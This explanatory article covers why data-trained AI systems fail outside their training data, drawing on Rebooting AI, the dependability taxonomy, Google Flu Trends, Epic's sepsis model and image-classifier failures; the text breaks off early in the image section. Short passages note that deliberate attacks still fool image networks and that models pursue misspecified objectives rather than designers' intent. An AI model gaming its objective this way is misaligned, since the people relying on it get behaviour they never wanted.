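# The dependability and safety of AI systems built on big data and deep learning

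## How these systems learn, and what the popular books say is wrong with them

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) learns from data. Engineers collect many examples and let a procedure adjust a mathematical model to match them, rather than writing rules for recognising a tumour or a pedestrian. In deep learning, the dominant form of this approach, the model is a neural network with many layers, and the procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its errors on the examples become small. Such systems transcribe speech, translate, sort photographs, steer taxis and draft legal documents. Some of them have also failed badly in use after doing well in tests. Engineers had terms for such failures long before deep learning, and since about 2016 a number of popular books have tried to explain them to general readers.

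### Fitting a network to data

Suppose engineers want a program that estimates a car's braking distance from its speed. They have three examples: 2 metres at 20 km/h, 4.5 metres at 30 km/h and 8 metres at 40 km/h. (The numbers follow a rule of thumb from German driving schools: take the speed in tens of km/h, square it and halve the result.) The program does not contain that rule. It contains only a formula with two adjustable numbers, the weights w and b:

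predicted distance = w × s + b

Here s is the speed in tens of km/h. Training starts from arbitrary weights, say w = 1 and b = 0. The predictions are then 2, 3 and 4 metres, which is correct at 20 km/h, 1.5 metres short at 30 and 4 metres short at 40. A loss function combines these errors into one number. A common choice is the mean squared error, which here is (0² + 1.5² + 4²) / 3, or about 6.1.

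The procedure then uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The slope is about −13.7 for w and −3.7 for b, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w lowers it faster. Each weight moves a small step against its slope, in this case 0.05 times the slope, which brings w to 1.68 and b to 0.18. The loss drops to about 1.4. After many repetitions, the weights settle near w = 3 and b = −4.17, where the loss is below 0.06 and no further adjustment lowers it.

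A neural network consists of many such formulas connected together. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple bend, such as replacing negative results with zero. Its output becomes an input to units in the next layer. The bends allow the network to follow curves and respond to combinations of inputs. Training works as it did for the two weights above, but with millions or billions of weights, and nothing in the procedure involves brakes, friction or momentum. *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate*, a London Review of Books review of several AI books, describes training as altering the weights until the network's output conforms to a predetermined target.

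### What a good test score promises

A network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples by heart, so a low loss on those examples proves little. Engineers therefore hold some of the data back, train on the rest, and measure the finished system on the part it has never met. For the braking program the results look like this:

| Speed | Distance by the rule | Program's estimate | Role of the case |
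|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.0 m | 1.8 m | training |
| 25 km/h | 3.1 m | 3.3 m | held out |
| 30 km/h | 4.5 m | 4.8 m | training |
| 35 km/h | 6.1 m | 6.3 m | held out |
| 40 km/h | 8.0 m | 7.8 m | training |
| 100 km/h | 50.0 m | 25.8 m | outside the data |

The program is off by about 20 centimetres on the held-out speeds, which is excellent, but at 100 km/h it gives only half the distance the car needs.

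The held-out test was valid here, but it covered fewer kinds of cases than a buyer might suppose. A held-out set is a sample from one source. If a system gets 50 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, the usual formula puts its error rate at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, but only for cases from that source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it takes more than one form. Motorway driving involves speeds that the training data lacked. On an icy road the speeds are familiar, but the right answers change because the car takes several times as long to stop. A larger network would not fix either problem. It would fit the curve between 20 and 40 km/h more closely, but the training data would still not constrain its output at 100 km/h.

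Both critics and practitioners of deep learning see a weakness when new data differ from the training data. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose book *Rebooting AI* (2019) attacks the reliance on deep learning, granted in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* that the technique is often very effective when there is an immense amount of training data and future examples are fundamentally similar to it. But they said small changes can break it, such as using a self-driving car in a different city from the one it was trained in, or giving white text on black to a reading program trained on black text on white. In a passage that Marcus (2020) quotes in *The Next Decade in AI*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors wrote that current methods seem weak at generalising beyond the training distribution, which practical use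 often requires.

Testing on held-out data can also miss a fault that was there from the start. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. If most of the sicker patients in a collection came from one hospital, the mark predicts illness equally well in the training and held-out images, because both come from the same collection. A system that has learned to recognise the hospital therefore scores highly. Only external validation, which tests the system on data from places or times not used to build it, is likely to expose the shortcut.

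### Dependability, and why an average can hide its absence

Such a test score does not establish whether a system is dependable, a term that engineers of computing systems had already defined. The standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004 after more than two decades of committee work on terminology. It defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. The term covers five attributes.

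- Availability is readiness for correct service. A chatbot that is down every afternoon lacks it, however good its answers.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service, or doing the intended task correctly and consistently over repeated use. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
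- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, which for a neural network includes tampering with its weights or its training data.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs. Neural networks are awkward here, since retraining to remove one fault changes weights that also contribute to other answers.

Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, and it can lie dormant for years. In the braking program, the fault is the lack of motorway speeds in the training data. It stays dormant in town but becomes active on the motorway, where it produces an error, the figure of 26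 metres. If the car relies on that figure to brake, the result is a failure. If an independent radar applies the brakes in time, the error does not cause a failure. Avizienis and colleagues call this fault tolerance, and list it beside preventing faults, removing them and forecasting how many remain.

They observe that a service can fail either because it does not meet its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Conventional software usually has a written specification. In deep learning, the training examples and the loss function largely take its place, and a system can fully satisfy both while doing something nobody wanted.

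An average doesn't show where the errors fall or how much damage they do. Suppose a program estimates the distance a car needs to stop, and the car makes 98 of every 100 stops in town, at 20 to 40 km/h, and two on the motorway, at 100 km/h. The program is never more than 35 centimetres out in town, but both motorway estimates are 24 metres short, at the speed where a shortfall is most likely to kill. Its average error is still below a metre, and an evaluator who accepts any estimate within half a metre will report 98% accuracy. A second program with the same accuracy would be much safer if its misses were a metre each and scattered at random. *Rebooting AI*, in the extract printed with The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, makes this point by comparison with a car maker who announced that an engine worked 95% of the time without naming the temperatures at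 which it was safe to run.

Avizienis and colleagues therefore want a specification to state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for given classes of faults *and a given use environment*. *Dependability foundations*, university lecture slides based on their paper, gives the design target in avionics as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which the industry conventionally counts per hour of flight. A classifier that is 99% accurate errs once in a hundred decisions. The two figures measure different things, because most wrong classifications harm nobody, but the gap between them explains why a safety engineer may be unimpressed by a score that pleases a machine-learning researcher.

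The taxonomy defines trust as accepted dependence, and says that a system should be dependable enough for the degree to which people depend on it. People can therefore make a mistake even when the system has not changed, by relying on it more than its record justifies. This overreliance is the first problem that *Rebooting AI* describes.

### The argument of *Rebooting AI*

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. Davis, also at New York University, works on common-sense reasoning. Their opening chapter, "Mind the Gap", gives three reasons people overrate AI. The notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP25 Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* list them as the gullibility gap, the illusory progress gap and the robustness gap.

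The gullibility gap is the tendency to credit machines with understanding. The book's example is Google's Talk to Books, which the news site Quartz announced in 2018 as a tool that would answer any question by reading thousands of books. The chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* explains how the program worked. Google had turned the sentences of 100,000 books into lists of numbers, and the program returned the twenty sentences whose numbers were closest to those of the question. In the chapter's test, six of the twenty answers to the question of who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver identified Judas. When the question said "30 coins" instead, a tenth of the answers did, and when it also said "sold out" instead of "betrayed", none did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has described this tendency as a law: people who see an AI system perform one task immediately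 estimate its competence in related areas, and their estimates are usually far too high.

The illusory progress gap is the habit of mistaking success on a narrow task for progress on the general one. Machines have beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy!. But the publisher's summary of Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI* stresses that these are closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the world is open-ended. In The Economist, Marcus gave radiology as an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs within five or ten years. About four years later, Marcus said, machines had replaced none of them, because the job also includes reading patient histories and reasoning about how words and images fit together.

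The robustness gap is the assumption that a system which works in some circumstances will work in all of them. A buyer who assumes this can run into distribution shift. A vehicle may cope with highways but fail on a crowded city street in a snowstorm, and a diagnostic system may do well with common diseases but miss rare ones. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus calls such unusual circumstances edge cases and argues that more complicated domains tend to produce more of them. Each edge case is improbable, but together they form a "long tail" that may be far from negligible, and Brooks expects that finding and fixing them will take decades.

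Marcus and Davis's larger claim is about the technique itself, not people's expectations of it. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, their New York Times article of September 2019, they argue that AI needs more than to get better at what it already does. Their argument is roughly that deep learning detects statistical patterns, which suffice when new cases resemble past ones, as in photo tagging. An open-ended setting keeps producing situations with no close precedent, and a system can handle those only if it knows how things work, for example that objects occupy one place at a time, that people live between a birth and a death, and that causes have effects. A system without this knowledge will go wrong in ways its developers cannot foresee, and more data of the same kind will not supply it. One of their examples is a network that tells Siamese cats from the baseball player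 Derek Jeter. Two cats in one picture are unremarkable, but two Derek Jeters mean that someone has doctored it, and the labels don't include that information.

The book's evidence for this is vivid but thin. Much of it consists of questions that Marcus and Davis typed into products, which shows that failures occurred but not how often they occur. To their credit, they repeated the experiments in the summer of 2019 and published the results on the updates page for *Rebooting AI*. Google could now list the current Supreme Court, which it had got wrong in 2018. Talk to Books did better on a Harry Potter question, which they thought was probably because new books contained the answer as an explicit list. It did worse on a question about Judas, falling from six correct answers to three. The translation results are the most telling, because a fix that works for one sentence but not for a very similar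 one is better evidence of the robustness gap than any single error. Google Translate now correctly translated into French a sentence about an electrician who works on Sundays, but failed when they replaced "electrician" with "engineer".

Two claims should be kept separate because later evidence bears on them differently. The first is that the systems of 2019 were undependable outside familiar conditions, which few specialists disputed. The second is that the shortcomings are *inherent* to deep learning, as MIT Technology Review put it when reporting a debate between Marcus and the machine-learning executive Danny Lange. The second claim is a prediction about every future system trained the same way, and it is false if enough varied data can give a network a working grasp of time, space and causality without anyone building it in. The London Review of Books critic accepted that machine-learning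 systems do not learn causal models and struggle to tell coincidences from general laws. But the critic found it hard to believe that the book's alternative, which combines learning with explicit knowledge of the world, was the only way forward after decades of failure. The book pairs this alternative with the engineering discipline that keeps bridges from falling down.

### Other popular books, other complaints

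The best-known books on AI's failings give different diagnoses. Two others from 2019 take positions close to that of Marcus and Davis. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that machines lack the human ability to grasp meaning through abstraction and analogy, and that people are likely to give them too much autonomy before noticing. In *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Janelle Shane uses comedy to argue that the danger comes from programs that are not clever enough, and that solve the problem literally set for them instead of the one their makers intended.

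In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil objects to scoring systems in credit, hiring, schooling and policing that are opaque, operate on a large scale and harm the people they score, who are often poor and have no means of appeal. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024, second edition 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that programs that generate text and images have real if uneven uses, but that programs sold to predict what individual people will do mostly do not work, because the social world is hard to predict with any method.

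Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the trouble grows as machines improve. *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that a highly capable machine pursuing a fixed objective will be dangerous whenever that objective leaves out something people care about, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people's behaviour. Marcus and Davis share some of Russell's worries but disagree with him here. In their New York Times article, they expect fears of a machine that turns the whole world into paper clips to recede once machines have a rich conceptual understanding, because a system that can conceptualise harm can follow an instruction to avoid it. Russell would reply that a machine can understand harm without having a reason to avoid it. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) reports on researchers who ran into the same difficulty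 in working systems, where a model learned what its data or rewards specified and not what its designers intended.

In his later book, *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus shifts his focus from the technology to the companies and calls for public pressure and regulation. In an extract that Fortune published as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, he asks why people fell for the industry's over-hyped and often messianic story.

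### How far the systems have moved since 2019

The 2019 books judged systems much weaker than today's. In their chapter on reading, Marcus and Davis report a test from November 2018 of a leading reading program on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They gave it a short passage from a children's novel in which a boy named Almanzo finds a wallet and returns it to a Mr. Thompson. The program answered two of four simple questions correctly, and named Mr. Thompson as the person who found the wallet. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to answer and act, now routinely handle such questions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in March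 2023, the figure was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. Few readers of *Rebooting AI* would have expected this from systems that still fundamentally learn by adjusting weights to reduce a loss, and it counts against the stronger claim that the technique itself prevented such progress. It is much less useful for judging whether the systems are dependable, because METR's measure requires them to succeed only half the time.

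## Health predictions that failed outside their data: Google Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model

Medicine is a good place to test claims about dependability because predictions can eventually be checked against case counts. Google Flu Trends estimated the amount of influenza in the United States from people's search engine queries. The Epic sepsis model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Both looked accurate on their developers' data but did much worse, for different reasons, when outside researchers compared their predictions with records from other times or other hospitals.

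### Fifty million queries and 1,152 observations

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, but the figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google set out to remove this delay in 2008, reasoning that people who feel ill search for symptoms and remedies straight away.

*Social media*, a review of tools for outbreak surveillance, describes the method. Google took 50 million common search queries and worked out how the popularity of each one rose and fell over time. It tested the queries one at a time to see how closely each followed the CDC's figures, kept the 45 that matched best, and added them together. The final formula was a straight line, much like the one for braking distance:

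log-odds of a flu visit = w × log-odds of a flu search + b

The log-odds of a share p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which spreads out small percentages so that a straight line can fit them. Google initially reported 97% agreement with the CDC's data.

The risk of overfitting in Google Flu Trends came from query selection, because 50 million candidates were compared with just 1,152 data points. The model itself, a straight line, was too simple to memorise much. If only one irrelevant query in a million happened to follow the flu figures closely enough to be selected, 50 million candidates would yield about 50 such queries, more than enough to fill all 45 places. Flu's seasonality makes such accidents more likely, because anything that rises in December and fades by spring will roughly match it. Searches about high-school basketball did, and the developers removed them by hand. Manual removal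 could not catch a query that sounded medical but followed the calendar, and a test on more ordinary winters would not have exposed one either, since the coincidence recurs every winter.

The coincidence ended in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread outside the usual season. Google Flu Trends missed the first American wave of the pandemic, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports. That September, Google built a new version using data from the start of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the CDC, compared it with the original in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* and found that the new version followed the second wave better.

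### Two years of overestimates

The 2009 version of Google Flu Trends ran for four years with few changes. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. It overestimated flu levels in the 2011–12 season by more than 50%, and in February 2013 the journal Nature reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the proportion of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It also put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late.

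Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a simple statistical model, which is more damaging than the size of its errors. The model projected the CDC's delayed figures forward and adjusted for the time of year. Over the period after it was fitted, its mean absolute error was 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google. Even three-week-old CDC data was a better guide to current flu levels than Google's live estimate.

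Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the high estimates than alarming news coverage, which many people blamed. News coverage prompts healthy people to search for flu and may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it cannot easily explain two years of high estimates, and earlier flu scares had not caused the same trouble. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could have led users to search for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold, and both kinds of search rose and fell with the system's errors. Outsiders could not settle the question because Google never published the 45 queries the system used. If this explanation is right, Google's engineers caused the distribution shift themselves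 by improving the search engine in a way that spoiled the data for Flu Trends.

The search data were still useful. One week's error helped to predict the next, so regular correction against the official count could have removed much of the error. A model that combined Google's estimates with the delayed CDC figures and Google's own recent errors cut the mean absolute error to 0.232, lower than either source alone. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Google's figures in a similar way, to fill in the latest weeks that the CDC had not yet published. In 2015 Yang, Santillana and Kou published ARGO, which outperformed Google's system by combining search data with past official counts and re-estimating its weights every week from the most recent two years. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who are among the best-known critics of Google Flu Trends, agree in *Twitter*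 (2014), a reply to other researchers, that its problems are not inherent to big data.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The evidence indicates that the search data carried useful information about flu, but that Google relied on a fixed relationship between searches and illness for years after the official figures had shown it to be wrong.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is often hard to recognise while it is developing.

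Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, and in 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis from those records. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a risk score between 0 and 100, and a penalty during training keeps the weights small. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The software calculates a new score about every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, an alert prompts staff to consider whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.

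Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

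Researchers usually grade such a model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

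Sensitivity, the share of cases that a model detects, is a different measure from the AUROC and depends on the threshold. At Michigan's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

### What one alert was worth

A nurse who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient really has or will develop sepsis. This is the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. Scaled down to 1,000 hospitalisations, the Michigan results look like this:

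| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 patients with an alert, 22 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model correctly raised no alert for 775 of the 934 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. But because so many patients did not have sepsis, the remaining 17% accounted for 159 false alerts, compared with 22 correct ones.

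The same arithmetic works as a formula, with the prevalence being the share of all patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A far better model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, would still be wrong in about six out of ten alerts at this prevalence. If only 1% of patients had sepsis, eleven out of twelve alerts would be false. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 934 of these 1,000 patients, while Epic's model was right about 797.

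Epic disputed the study. In *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company told Fierce Healthcare that the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The point about tuning is fair, but changing the threshold would not have fixed the model's poor performance. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have reduced the share of cases caught, which was already no more than a third. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on any one threshold.

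Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's statement that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Wong and colleagues had used the same 183 patients as evidence of the model's weakness. They were the sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all sepsis cases. Both descriptions are accurate. The model flagged about 38 patients in total for each one in this group, and whether that was worthwhile depends on what else staff could have done with the time.

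False alarms also change how staff respond to true ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as the model's errors.

The Epic model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals that would benefit most from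 a working alarm.

### Why Epic's own test looked better

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the 2021 validation, attributed the discrepancy to Epic's definitions rather than a simple miscalculation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments and hospitals apply differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model's target was therefore sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A model can score well against that target without helping to find the patients whom doctors overlook.

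The model's inputs made this worse, because they reflect what doctors already suspect. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, the order goes into the electronic record that the model draws its data from, and the score rises. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

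*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) evaluated the Epic sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It evaluated the model three times, each time excluding more of the scores produced late in the patient's stay.

| Scores they counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
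| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the top row looks respectable, but it includes scores from after the patient had sepsis. The bottom row covers the period when a warning could give a doctor new information, and there the model did slightly worse than chance. This drop in performance matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

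One explanation for part of the fall is that the record holds less data earlier in a stay, which makes the task harder for any model. To separate this effect from the Epic model's dependence on clinicians' actions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that the shortage of early data explains a good part of the decline and that dependence on clinicians' actions explains some of the rest. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

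Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations using the same model in different workflows had published reports of positive effects on patients. That is possible, because an alert can help even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by getting a pharmacist or a second nurse involved. But Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in how quickly patients received antibiotics.

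A stricter definition of sepsis doesn't entirely solve the timing problem. Many researchers now use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read the histories of eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict onset five hours ahead and still alert clinicians two hours after the average time they would have started antibiotics.

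### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and let hospitals refit the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the new version. It covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had refitted the model to local data. The new version produced the live alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

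The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. When the analysis included only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, a test the old version had failed, the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The 2021 results are therefore out of date as an assessment of Epic's current product.

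The improved model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get an alarm that performed very differently. The model was also unreliable during a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded as many as 30% of the sepsis cases at one site for this reason. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

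The measured accuracy of a sepsis model can depend heavily on whether evaluators assess it once per hospitalisation or prediction by prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised Epic model, without local refitting, on 31,951 hospitalisations at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence doctors' behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.86 under the usual method, which takes the maximum score from each hospitalisation. When successive predictions were each checked against the following eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

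The usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the scores shortly before onset, which leaves out earlier false alarms. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The result at Tufts is lower than comparable figures from the four systems, where the AUROC for individual predictions over 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. Local refitting may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also calculated the figures differently.

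### The contrary case of TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which does the same job as Epic's model and has a better record. At clinicians' request, the version in use raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. It also accounted for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives results for 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, where TREWS produced 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 89% evaluation rate is much higher than the 13% of Epic alerts that staff acknowledged elsewhere, although the hospitals and procedures were different.

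A 2022 cohort study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine, also provides evidence about deaths. It covered more than 590,000 encounters. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have reacted faster on better-staffed wards, or to patients with more obvious and treatable infections. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records.

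*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured outcomes in practice. One of the three was a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand. When staff had the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under ordinary care.

A score that works in one group of hospitals may not work in others. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to bring TREWScore, an earlier score in the same line of work, to a hospital in Utrecht. They found that the patients, the available measurements and the definition of the outcome differed between the two settings.

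### The same fault in deep networks

Google Flu Trends fitted a straight line, and the Epic sepsis model used a weighted sum and later a collection of decision trees. Neither is a deep network. This bears on Marcus and Davis's criticism of deep learning, because it shows that these faults are not limited to deep learning. Any method that fits patterns to past data, however simple, can pick up a seasonal coincidence or a sign that a doctor already suspects an illness. Such faults are easier to find in a simpler model. Someone with access to Epic's formula can see that antibiotics are among the inputs, but a network that analyzes X-rays takes raw pixels as input, and nobody can look up which feature it uses.

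In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the Maryland images. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.86 on the combined collection. The network reached 0.93 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. In a separate test, networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system had produced an image. These results show that identifying the hospital was an available and useful shortcut, though they don't prove that the pneumonia network relied on it in every case.

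In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections, which let the networks take shortcuts. The networks responded to features such as text markers at the edges of the image, and their accuracy dropped on X-rays from other hospitals. Mirugwe cites 2024 research in which chest X-ray models could predict a patient's race, sex and age, and used such traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

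Equipment can make a program less accurate even when the program has not learned a shortcut. Mirugwe also reports that a program for detecting diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 87% in validation but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14%. At 14%, it would wrongly flag 86 of every 100 people without the disease. The program did worse partly because the clinics used cameras that work without dilating the pupil and take poorer images.

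External validation is still far from routine. Mirugwe reports that American regulators had authorised 950 medical devices with AI by November 2024, and that 60 of these were later recalled, mostly because of diagnostic errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Weak models can also stay in use after poor validation results are published. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to Epic's revised sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

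## Image classifiers that fail on turned, altered or unfamiliar objects

Researchers find out which features an image network relies on by changing the picture and checking whether the answer changes. Between about 2013 and 2019 they turned objects over, slightly altered pixels, swapped textures and collected new photographs, and accuracy fell each time. Newer networks have since replaced those networks and handle unusual viewpoints much better, but deliberate attacks still work on them, and they often miscount the legs of an animal shown with an extra one.

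### The overturned school bus

One of the best-known pictures of an AI failure, from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), shows a school bus lying on its side, which Google's Inception-v3 network labelled a snowplow. The network had learned from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories that was the field's standard benchmark for years. It classified about 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

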